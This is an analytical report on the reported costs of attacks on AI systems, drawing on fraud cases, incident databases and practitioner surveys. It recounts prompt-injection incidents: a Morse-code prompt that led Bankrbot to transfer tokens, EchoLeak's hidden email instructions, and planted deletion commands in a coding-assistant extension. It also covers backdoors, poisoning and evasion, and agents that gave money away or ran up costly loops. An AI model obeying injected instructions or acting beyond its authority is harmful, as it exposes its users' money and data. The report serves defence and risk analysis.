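MITRE reports that a fraud on the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service involved $77 million. Two people set up a shell company, got past the face check and issued fake invoices through the tax system. ATLAS describes this as money they collected, while a fact sheet from MITRE (2023) calls it "losses".

Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. That is the total written on the invoices, and it is probably neither what the treasury lost nor what the sellers earned. A company that buys a fake invoice can use it to claim an expense it never had, so the treasury loses the tax on that amount, and the seller earns a fee. 袁 (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, a Chinese newspaper report on what appears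 to be the same case, describes the documents as ordinary VAT invoices, which generally do not let the buyer reclaim VAT. If buyers had used every invoice to reduce their taxable profits, the treasury would have lost 125 million yuan (about $19 million) at China's standard corporate tax rate of 25%.

The fraudsters bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. An app turned each photograph into a video of a face that nodded, blinked and opened its mouth. A modified phone then sent this video to the tax system instead of a picture from its camera. The system accepted the video as a live person, so this was an evasion attack, although it also depended on tampering with the phone. 袁 reports that the people involved used the same trick to help others get into payment, security and consumer apps, but gives no loss figures for those.

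The sum in the ID.me case is more reliable because California paid it out. MITRE reports that the man in wigs filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. NIST cites the prosecutors' description, which puts the sum at $2.5 million. In May 2023, a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

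MITRE's account also makes it doubtful that the face matching failed. The selfie and the photograph on the fake licence showed the same man in the same wig, so the system matched them correctly. He deceived the automated identity check because it accepted a forged licence, and a more accurate face recognition model might not have stopped him.

Many other ATLAS entries describe exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible, and some of the real incidents did no known damage. In July 2025, for example, someone slipped instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q. Amazon distributed the extension, but a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running.

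### AI agents that gave money away

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok replies to posts on the social network X, and a separate program called Bankrbot carries out transactions when it reads commands there. The attacker sent a prompt in Morse code, and Bankrbot transferred 3 billion DRB tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

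The final loss was much smaller. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, about 80% of the funds had come back, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. The attacker had given the wallet a digital collectible that helped unlock the transfer tools.

This was prompt injection, but Grok may have done little wrong, since decoding Morse code is a normal request. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* blames the surrounding system for giving the model's output too much authority, and suggests approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation. With a limit of $100 per transfer, the same trick would have cost at most $100 each time.

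It is unclear whether anyone attacked Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that managed a joke cryptocurrency. On 22 February 2026, after an X user posted a sob story, the agent sent away tokens worth about $250,000. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a blog post, lists the case as a theft. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), apparently describing the same transfer, reports that the bot had meant to send a small tip. If so, the user persuaded the agent to send money, but the size of the transfer was a mistake. The size of the loss also depends on when the tokens are valued, since they rose to about $441,000 over the following days.

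An agent can lose money without being attacked. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant. A financial company's accounting agent found a corrupted record and kept trying to fix it, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour. The bill was about $50,000, a quarter to a third of the amount that left the Grok wallet.

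Other losses involve AI only on the attacker's side. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) reports over $600 million in cryptocurrency thefts and links them to groups that used AI to impersonate people and search for software flaws. The OECD's monitor treats this as an AI incident, but its description mentions no attack on a victim's model. In a total of the losses in such a database, this entry would far outweigh the rest.

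| Case | Reported sum | What the sum measures | Did someone attack a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency thefts, 2026 | Over $600 million | Total stolen | None reported |
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | $76–77 million | Amounts written on fake invoices | Yes, the check for a live face |
| ID.me, 2020–2021 | At least $3.4 million | Benefits paid on false claims | Yes, an automated identity check, mainly with forged licences |
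| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | About $250,000 | Value of tokens when sent | Unclear |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | $150,000–200,000 | Value of tokens before most came back | Yes, by prompt injection |
| Accounting agent, reported in 2026 | About $50,000 | Charges for paid requests | No |

### What the surveys report

Kroll, a risk advisory firm that sells cybersecurity services, commissioned a survey of 1,000 security decision-makers in ten countries. Security incidents involving AI applications or models had affected 76% of their organisations in the past two years, and 27% reported costs above $1 million.

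Of 300 executives surveyed by WitnessAI, 43% put the past year's cost of AI-related incidents at $2 million or more, according to *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026). WitnessAI sells software for monitoring and controlling how companies use AI.

IBM sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In the latest edition, the average breach cost $4.99 million, and more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). Incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average, compared with $4.70 million for the rest (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*).

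| | Kroll | WitnessAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 security decision-makers at companies with annual revenue of at least $50 million | 200 vice presidents and 100 top executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach |
| Period | Survey in November and December 2025 | 12 months before the survey, published in July 2026 | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 |
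| What counted | "AI-related security incidents" | AI-related incidents, including "operational" ones in at least one question | Data breaches, with several overlapping categories for AI |
| Main result | 27% above $1 million | 43% at $2 million or more | Average of $5.33 million when AI was involved |

The descriptions of what counted come from the published findings. Neither Kroll's announcement nor Lagonsin's article quotes the question about cost, so Kroll's $1 million could be the cost of one incident or the total for two years. Kroll also describes 27% as "almost one-third", though it is much closer to a quarter.

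WitnessAI's results are hard to reconcile. While 43% of respondents reported a yearly total of at least $2 million, only 21% said that their most significant incident had cost $1 million or more. If the most significant incident was also the most expensive, at least 22% of respondents must have reached $2 million through incidents that each cost less than $1 million, which would take at least three incidents in a year. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many respondents were guessing, or counted different things in the two answers.

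WitnessAI found that 17% of respondents, or 51 people, put the annual total between $10 million and $24.9 million. If each worked for a different organisation, their answers imply combined losses of at least $510 million a year. In Kroll's survey, the 27% represents 270 organisations with combined costs of at least $270 million. Losses in the public cases of manipulated agents described above total less than $500,000. Companies have good reasons to keep losses quiet, but they would have to be hiding hundreds of millions of dollars to explain the whole difference.

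### Why these are not the costs of attacks on models

The main problem is that the term "AI incident" can cover more than attacks on models. If an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot, data may leak, but nobody has attacked a model. A criminal who clones a manager's voice to request a payment is attacking a person. WitnessAI's "operational" incidents could include something like the accounting agent's $50,000 loop. All three can cost money, and a company may reasonably count them together, but defences against data poisoning would not prevent any of them.

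IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and that these breaches cost about $6 million on average. It separately reports breaches that targeted AI models or applications, which made up 21% of the total, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The law firm defines this second group as incidents that compromised AI systems, training data or infrastructure.

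The $5.33 million average seems to cover a wider group. If p is the share of breaches that involved AI, and the three averages come from the same 602 organisations, then:

5.33p + 4.70(1 − p) = 4.99

This gives p = 0.46, more than twice the 21% of breaches that targeted AI systems. The most likely explanation is that the $5.33 million also includes shadow AI, employees' use of AI tools their company hasn't approved. Baker Donelson puts such incidents at 43%, with an average cost of $5.39 million. The extra $630,000 for a breach involving AI may therefore have more to do with careless staff than with attacks on models.

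Even the breaches that did target AI systems often began with ordinary security failures. The most common causes were compromised software connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). If someone copies a customer database through an unprotected connection to a chatbot, the company has a costly breach of an AI application, but NIST would probably treat much of it as a conventional cybersecurity problem.

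Respondents also have to estimate their losses, because few companies record AI incidents separately in their accounts. Only 46% of WitnessAI's respondents said that their chief financial officer actively models AI-specific risk and return. A vice president may know what the company paid outside investigators but not how many customers it lost. One very large loss can also make the average unrepresentative. If nine companies lose $100,000 each and a tenth loses $49 million, the average loss is about $5 million.

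Finally, Kroll, WitnessAI and IBM sell products or services that a worried executive might buy. Their figures may still be accurate, and Ponemon has studied real breaches for IBM for 21 years. But a sponsor chooses what to ask and which result to headline, and a broad definition of "AI incident" produces a more alarming number.

These surveys can also miss losses. A lender that never discovers the poisoned records will not report them, and IBM's study covers only data breaches, so it may leave out a fraudulent loan or a copied model. Their figures are therefore not a reliable upper limit on the cost of attacks, even though they include many other losses.

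### Losses by attack and by application

Grosse and colleagues concluded from their survey that monitoring the security of machine learning in practice might be useful. For costs, that would mean recording losses separately for each attack and each application, such as credit scoring or spam filtering, which no one appears to have done.

The closest estimates come from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which reports average losses of $6.07 million from model inversion attacks and $5.89 million from prompt injection. Baker Donelson adds that data poisoning was also among the costliest attacks, but gives no amount. IBM does not say how many cases each average rests on. The averages cover about 126 organisations (21% of 602), spread over several types of attack, so some may come from a dozen cases or fewer. The $180,000 gap between model inversion and prompt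 injection could easily be due to chance.

Some respondents may also have reported other data leaks as "model inversion". For example, a chatbot that hands over customer records from a connected database has leaked data without revealing anything about its training. The averages don't show how much the attack on the model added to the cost, either. A company that loses a million customer records has to investigate, notify people and win back their trust whether the thief used prompt injection or a stolen password.

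Even the average cost for a single industry combines every kind of breach. The average breach in financial services cost $6.29 million, but a bank cannot use that figure to estimate what an attack on its credit model would cost. To calculate its expected loss, the bank would also need the probability of an attack, which it cannot get from IBM's study because every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach.

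## When practitioners say an attack is irrelevant to them, are they right?

Practitioners who dismiss an attack because outsiders cannot reach their training data or query their model are often right. They are more likely to be wrong when they misunderstand what the attack requires or overlook indirect routes, such as public data or models made by other firms. Few practitioners report past attacks, but this is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few practitioners look for them.

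### Reasons for dismissing an attack

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues also asked people why they considered an attack irrelevant, and coded the answers the same way they coded the harms. One reply could contain several reasons. A dash means there is no published count.

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not apply to the way the firm uses its model | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 42 |
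| Outsiders lack the necessary access | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 35 |
| Nobody would bother, or gain from it | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Human checks or another defence prevent it | 10 | 4 | – | – | 14 |
| Too hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 | 10 |
| The data is not sensitive | – | – | 9 | – | 9 |
| *Replies explaining why the attack is irrelevant* | *51* | *49* | *45* | *40* | *185* |

The top two rows overlap. One respondent whose firm trained its model on its own clinical studies thought tampering was unlikely. The coders attributed this view to the firm's use of the model, but the argument is about access.

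Nine people dismissed membership inference because their data was not sensitive, and one of them said it was "publicly available anyway". That reasoning holds if the only concern is exposing private information, but a firm may also not want to reveal what it trained on. For example, a photographer could use membership inference to support a claim that the firm had used her pictures without permission.

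Doubts about the attacker's motivation are harder to check, but there is some support for them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what reports of attacks on AI agents should contain, cites studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on models.

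However, a firm can easily overlook a motive. The employees who sabotaged data labelling at the partner firm felt threatened by automation, so they had a reason to make the model worse even without profiting from its mistakes. They already had access to the data, so keeping outsiders away from it would not have helped. Five respondents dismissed poisoning because people checked or curated their data, but here the people handling the data were the attackers.

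### How often outsiders have access

For their 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners between April and July 2023 and asked what outsiders could reach. Training data was closed to outsiders at 71.6% of respondents' projects, and 48.1% allowed no outside queries. The researchers then worked out how often outsiders had the access that each attack needs:

| Attack | Access needed | Share of respondents |
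|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, using the model's parameters | The model itself, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without the parameters | The ability to submit inputs, usually with sight of the outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
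| Membership inference | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | 37.3% |

The last two figures differ even though the attacks need the same access, probably because the researchers excluded cases where what the attacker wants is already public.

These shares are a little too low because the 271 respondents include people who skipped questions. Of those who said whether outsiders could query their model, about 45% said yes.

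The dismissals based on access look reasonable, since these figures suggest closed systems are common enough that they could all have been right. Only 14 of the 139 people in the earlier survey (10%) dismissed poisoning because outsiders could not reach their data, and only seven (5%) dismissed model stealing because outsiders could not query their model. We cannot check any individual's answer because the two surveys had separate samples.

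An attacker who can query a model may still fail, because the attack may need more queries than the model's owner allows. In the 2023 survey, 15.6% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, another 15.6% set no limit, and about 29% allowed at least 100. Of the 40 published model stealing attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared, only five needed fewer than 100 queries. A strict limit therefore helps if the attacker cannot get around it by opening more accounts. The companies accused of copying Claude allegedly opened thousands.

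The survey's figures on query limits are not entirely consistent. While 48.1% of respondents said outsiders could not query their model, only 36.5% put the number of possible queries at zero. Some respondents may have been thinking of their clients in one answer and of the general public in the other.

### Indirect routes

The questionnaire counted both employees and clients as part of the company. A firm that lets 500 business clients query its model could therefore truthfully answer that outsiders have no access, even though any of those clients could try to copy the model.

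Closed datasets often contain public data. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, at least 42% used some public data and 47.1% used none. For 10%, more than three-quarters of the training data came from public sources. Suppose a lender adds online reviews of small businesses to its loan records. Anyone can post a false review before the lender collects it, even if nobody outside the company can open the finished dataset.

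The share of public data is only an upper limit on what an attacker could change. Someone who posts false reviews on a website controls only those reviews. Of 16 poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues looked at, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, which would be hard to do this way. Other attacks need much less, such as the one described earlier that made a model mistake trucks for cars by changing 0.5% of the labels.

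A backdoor can also arrive in a model that the firm gets from somebody else. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others, meaning they trained them further on their own data. Only 24.3% used no outside models. If the original model contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, the attacker never needs to touch the firm's data. The 4.7% figure for backdoors leaves this route out. However, the 48.1% figure only measures how many respondents depend on a supplier, and the chance that the supplier's model has a backdoor may be very small.

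People who knew more about AI security did not report more restricted systems. Whoever decides how open a system is may be thinking mainly about the product. But people who knew more about AI in general, and firms with more experience using it, tended to use less public data.

### Language models and agents

The 2023 survey is a poor guide to systems built on language models because it excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and it took place before most firms had agents. No later survey appears to have measured outside access to these systems in the same way.

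Prompt injection makes access much easier to get. At the fictional lender, only loan officers can use the assistant that summarises documents, but applicants write or supply the documents it reads. They can therefore give it instructions without logging in or seeing its answers. A member of staff could truthfully say that outsiders cannot query the assistant, but that would not rule out this attack. An applicant may need only one document, whereas most of the evasion attacks in the 2023 comparison needed at least 100 queries.

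Pustozerova and colleagues list four flaws in such systems recorded in 2025 and 2026, three in Microsoft's Copilot products and one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. One, EchoLeak, let an outsider obtain confidential information by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email and send the information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

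If the lender's assistant keeps notes between cases, instructions in one applicant's bank statement could influence its summary of another applicant's statement. The fact that outsiders cannot query the model is therefore a much weaker reason to dismiss an attack on an agent than an attack on a scoring model that reads only the lender's own records.

Despite greater exposure, Pustozerova and colleagues still find relatively few documented attacks on AI systems in operation. They recommend acting early because the impact could be high.

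### Misunderstood attacks

Some practitioners dismiss attacks that their own systems allow. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting mainly people already interested in it. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

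One engineer's firm offered its models to customers through a public interface. The engineer worried about evasion but believed it could "only happen on the backend of our company", where an intruder could alter the firm's data. However, an attacker can often find an evasive input by sending queries through the public interface. Mink and colleagues call this system vulnerable, which is slightly too strong because nobody tested it.

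A manager in banking relied on the company's general security measures and said, "In terms of security, I think we are covered". But clients could query models that the company had trained on confidential financial data. Passwords and firewalls keep strangers out, but they don't stop a client from trying membership inference through access the company has granted. The company might be able to identify the client afterwards from its logs, if anyone knew what to look for.

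Several answers in the 2022 survey contain similar mistakes. Of the 49 replies that dismissed evasion, Grosse and colleagues marked five as confused because the respondents talked about training data. Another respondent relied on encryption, access controls and logging, which would not stop a customer from submitting a crafted input.

Other doubtful answers were counted as ordinary objections about how the firm used its model. One practitioner thought membership inference very unlikely because the model had learned from old news and now processed new articles. But an attacker who can query the model can submit an old article. Another practitioner argued that someone would have to corrupt podcast recordings at several distributors at once, but whoever makes a podcast could alter the recording before sending it out.

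Mink and colleagues noticed that people easily misunderstood the attacks even after hearing a definition and examples, and that only a detailed discussion cleared this up. Respondents to the 2022 survey had two sentences about each attack and could not ask questions, so misunderstandings may explain more of their dismissals than the five the researchers marked.

Some practitioners may never have considered the attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a literature review, reports that almost two-thirds of respondents to a 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of four common attacks.

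### Few reported attacks, little monitoring

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 people (17.3%) said someone had circumvented their AI systems, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. Only five (3.6% of the sample) described what the researchers classed as attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as botnets, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

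Even the five reports are uncertain. Two described errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The other three described sabotage by labellers, job seekers gaming a system, and models "being retrained to provide false outputs". But the count leaves out cases that people mentioned elsewhere in the questionnaire, such as users trying to work out what would trigger a spam filter. Some of the nine vague answers may also have concerned real attacks.

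Respondents did not expect many attacks either. About half (49.6%) thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely.

These answers are less reassuring because firms don't look for attacks. None of the 21 people interviewed by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks, and only one had tested a model's vulnerability to them before release. Several monitored accuracy or waited for clients to complain, and one team compared its current data with the previous month's. These methods might catch crude poisoning, but probably not a backdoor or a single loan application crafted to evade the model.

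One participant who worked in defence took attacks on models seriously "because we see it all the time". A defence agency has unusually determined enemies, but this participant also had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security and could recognise an attack.

In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged 50, and a quarter were below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Random answers would produce roughly the same result, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis.

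A simple calculation shows how little a lack of reports can tell a firm. If p is the probability that someone has attacked a system, d is the chance of noticing an attack, and there are no false alarms, then:

probability of an attack when nobody has noticed one = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the lender initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has poisoned its data. If it would notice nine attacks out of ten, finding nothing should lower its estimate to about 2%. If it would notice only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

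### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are growing quickly, but most of their entries are not attacks on models. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By September, the numbering on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1,697. None of the newest entries involved an attack on a company's model. They included police officers misusing licence-plate readers, a medical transcription tool that invented drug use, and a man accused of making sexual deepfakes.

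In one breakdown, the AI Incident Database classified 76 of 988 incidents (7.7%) under privacy and security. That category also includes privacy leaks that involved no attacker, so attacks on AI systems probably made up a smaller share. Many more incidents (283) involved people using AI to harm others.

Much of the recent growth also comes from that group. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents from the same database, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. Most of these cases (329 of 426) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The trends are only indicative, according to the repository's *Harm Taxonomy* page, because reporting is voluntary and a language model classifies the incidents.

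Collections that focus on security have other problems. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 26 attack scenarios in MITRE's ATLAS for 2016 to 2024, and another 254 attacks by searching the AI Incident Database for words such as "attack". Such a search can also pick up physical violence, such as the database's recent entry about a man who used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack.

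Lambros and Wilson's collection is far larger, with 7,714 incidents, of which they could classify 6,639. About 95% of the classified incidents come from databases of software flaws, and developers may have fixed many of these flaws before any attacker used them.

The consultancy AIMultiple has a smaller catalogue of chatbot and agent failures, which lists 47 security exploits among 104 incidents in 2025 and 23 among 33 in the first five months of 2026. Recorded exploits rose from about 3.9 a month to 4.6, but chance or more news coverage could easily explain the increase.

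Many attacks may also never be recorded in a database. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that firms can handle data leaks through established procedures but often lack clear ways to detect or attribute model theft and crafted inputs. Public counts may therefore overstate how common data breaches are relative to the other harms. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found no practical standard for reporting attacks on AI systems and proposed one. Pustozerova and colleagues say there is still no such standard for agents. Companies can report attacks confidentially to a site run by MITRE, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, but these reports do not add to the public record.

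The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty depends on whether harm occurred, not on whether someone has compromised the system. If a lender found a backdoor in its scoring model before anyone used it to get a loan, the lender would probably not have to report it.

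## Do fears of these harms decide what companies spend on defence?

Companies that expect attacks tend to have more defences, but nobody has shown that fear of a particular harm, such as stolen intellectual property, determines how much a company spends or what it buys. A worried company may still do very little because no one is in charge of the problem or because defences cost money. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that spending on AI security is rising, but they seldom separate the defence of a company's own models from other AI security.

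### Concern without staff

All 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed said the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Most effort still went into ordinary security. "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," one security analyst said, adding that attacks on models looked futuristic.

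It is easy to call something important, especially in an interview about it, so the six are a better measure of commitment than the 28. But the six only said they were ready, which doesn't show that they acted.

Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models and were looking for guidance. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently by adding the three government organisations that had not properly answered. A table in the paper lists the 22 as not securing their machine learning systems at all. This is a stronger claim, because a firm without specialised tools may still restrict access to its training data.

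More concern would not necessarily have led companies to spend more on defence. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and a firm can't budget for defences it doesn't know about. Some also assumed that someone else had already provided the protection. Many security analysts believed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already hardened against these attacks, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to make them robust. Relying on the provider is only partly reasonable. If the fictional lender rents the language model that summarises bank statements, the provider can train it to resist hidden instructions, but only the lender can decide whether a summary is enough to approve a loan.

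### What goes with more mitigations

Grosse and colleagues tested whether concern was linked to action. They asked respondents which of seven approaches their organisation used to secure its AI: documentation, guidelines, "mitigations", fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. They measured defence by the number of approaches each respondent ticked, which averaged about 2.9. They then used a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several predictors at once.

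| Predictor | Scale | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past attacks | None to more than four | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Estimated risk of an attack in the next 12 months | 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.35 | 0.013 |
| Experience with AI | Seven stages, from indirect use to models in production for over five years | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.004 |
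| Company size | Six bands, from under 10 employees to over 500 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 | 0.87 |

A coefficient of 0.20 does not mean a fifth of an extra mitigation. This was an ordinal regression, which treats the outcome as ordered levels without assuming that the step from one mitigation to two equals the step from five to six. The model gives each organisation a hidden score:

score = 0.18 × past attacks + 0.20 × estimated risk + 0.15 × experience + 0.01 × size

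It also estimates seven cut-offs that divide the scores into the levels 0 to 7. A higher score makes a higher level more likely but does not guarantee it.

If the model puts the chance that an organisation has at least three mitigations at 50% when a respondent rates the risk at 1, the chance for an otherwise identical respondent who rates it at 2 would be 55% to 58%. At a rating of 5, it would be 69% to 79%. These are ranges because Grosse and colleagues do not say which of the two common versions of the model they used. The link is noticeable but loose, and many worried respondents worked for organisations with few mitigations.

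The coefficients also can't be ranked against each other, because one step means one more attack for the first predictor and one more stage of experience for the third, and the confidence intervals of the first three overlap almost completely. Even at the top of the interval for company size, going from the smallest band to the largest would add only 0.45 to the score, compared with 0.8 for going from the lowest estimated risk to the highest. But the largest band starts just above 500 employees, so it groups mid-sized manufacturers with global banks. Small firms can also afford documentation but not assigned staff, which may be why size seemed to matter in Kumar and colleagues' interviews.

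#### Cause and effect

Grosse and colleagues write in their abstract that the amount of defence "depends on" past attacks or the expected likelihood of becoming a target, but a questionnaire filled in once cannot establish cause. An attack may lead a firm to introduce security testing, but a firm that tests its systems and has an incident procedure will also notice more attacks. Most of the "past attacks" were also not clearly attacks on models.

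Estimated risk has a different weakness. The estimate came from one employee, often an engineer or a data scientist, while the mitigations belonged to the whole organisation. That employee may have had no say in the budget, and an interest in security may have made them aware of more mitigations than a colleague would be.

The 40 people who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning also reported more mitigations, an average of 3.45, compared with 2.72 for the other 99. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.0024 for this difference, which would be strong evidence, but its appendix gives 0.05, which is borderline. The appendix is almost certainly right, because its test statistic (U = 2403) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

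#### What nobody measured

The survey included no questions about money. A firm that wrote a page of guidelines and a firm that hired five security testers each get one point, so the count cannot show which firm spends more or is better protected.

The survey also did not connect harms with defences. Its risk question was about how likely an attack was, not how much damage it would do. Grosse and colleagues had data on the harms that people named, but did not test whether those people's employers had different mitigations from the rest. They also do not report testing the relevance ratings against the number of mitigations. The list of mitigations was too general for a proper test anyway. A firm afraid of model stealing would probably limit queries, and one afraid of poisoning would check where its data came from, but neither measure was a separate option on the list.

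A better survey would ask companies which harm worries them most, what they spent on each defence, and who approved the spending. It would ask the same companies again a year later to see whether the worry came before the spending.

### Why worried companies may still do nothing

The interviews by Mink and colleagues help explain why fears of these harms are only loosely linked to spending on defence. Only one of the 21 practitioners reported a team responsible for dealing with attacks on models. One said, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security," and several others assumed that the job belonged to the security staff, the web developers or the owner of the company. One participant had removed private information from the data without being asked, and a few others felt a personal duty to protect people's data, but a sense of duty does not itself provide money for defence.

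Splitting the work between teams makes it harder to see what needs defending. An attacker plants a backdoor while the firm is collecting data, the people who build the model have a chance to catch it, and the wrong output appears only once the model is in use. Several interviewees did not know how their data was collected, and some called it safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it. At the lender, the person who buys loan records may have heard that a broker is dishonest, while the person who trains the model has never heard of the broker. The banking manager who felt "covered" by the company's security team had never worked with that team on a project.

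Deadlines are another obstacle. An engineer whose projects had to fit into very short periods said, "There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses." A participant from the defence sector estimated that a company would need three or four specialists and "millions of dollars a year for all the resources". That is probably more than most firms need, but someone who takes the attacks seriously could still conclude from such an estimate that their company can't afford defence. None of the 21 participants knew of any ready-made tools, although free ones existed. Many said they would look for protection in the software libraries or cloud services they already used.

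#### When fear of loss argues against a defence

Some defences make a model less accurate, and several participants saw this as a reason not to use them. One analyst said that a bank does not want to lose money, so it cares a lot about accuracy and the security people would have to adapt. Another practitioner thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the whole project would otherwise collapse.

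Fear of financial loss can lead one manager to buy a defence and another to refuse it. Suppose the lender considers a filter that removes suspicious loan records before training. The filter also removes some unusual but honest records, which makes the model slightly worse, and the lender makes 100 more bad loans a year. At $4,000 each, those loans cost $400,000. The lender would lose that money every year, even if nobody ever tried to poison its data.

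Fear of one harm can also be a reason to reject a defence against another. Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single record has much influence on it. It makes membership inference harder, which should appeal to a lender worried about data breaches, but it usually makes the model less accurate, which leads to more wrong decisions. Most lenders presumably worry about both harms, so it is hard to predict whether a lender will buy this defence without knowing which it fears more.

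### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

More companies now set money aside for AI security. In Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026), 30% of organisations have a dedicated budget for it, up from 20% a year earlier, and another 53% pay for it out of their existing security budgets. Thales, which sells data security products, commissioned the survey of 3,120 security and IT professionals in 20 countries. The survey excluded companies with revenue below $100 million.

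A company can create a dedicated budget without spending more on defence. If the lender moves $200,000 from its general security budget into a new one labelled "AI", it joins the 30% with a dedicated budget, but its total spending stays the same. A firm without a separate budget may also spend more on defence than a firm that has one.

Security for AI ranked second among spending priorities in Thales' survey, after cloud security. About 25% of respondents put it in their top three, just ahead of identity and access management (24%), which controls who can log in to which systems. Only 7% ranked it first, compared with 10% for identity and access management and 14% for cloud security.

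The reasons people gave for concern do not closely match the harms in this report. The most common was how fast the technology is changing, which 70% put among their top three sources of AI risk. Rapid change may be a good reason to spend, but it isn't a harm. It could lead a firm to spread its spending across many defences, and the average organisation in the survey had six different tools for securing AI.

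Thales also found that 78% of chief executives, presidents and managing directors said their organisation had never had a breach of the systems on its own premises, compared with 58% of all respondents. Past attacks could have less effect on spending if the people who approve it haven't heard about them.

#### Is the money keeping up?

In late 2025, concern about AI attacks was still far more common than large increases in security spending. *AI Cyber Threats Outpacing Defense Capabilities* (2025), a Boston Consulting Group survey, found that 53% of executives ranked AI cyber threats among their organisation's top three risks, but only 5% of companies had significantly increased their security budget because of AI attacks. The gap resembles the one between the 28 and the six in Kumar and colleagues' interviews. However, the survey concerned attacks in which criminals use AI, and the 5% excludes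 companies that raised their budgets moderately. Hiring was an obstacle as well as money, since 69% had difficulty finding people who understood both AI and security.

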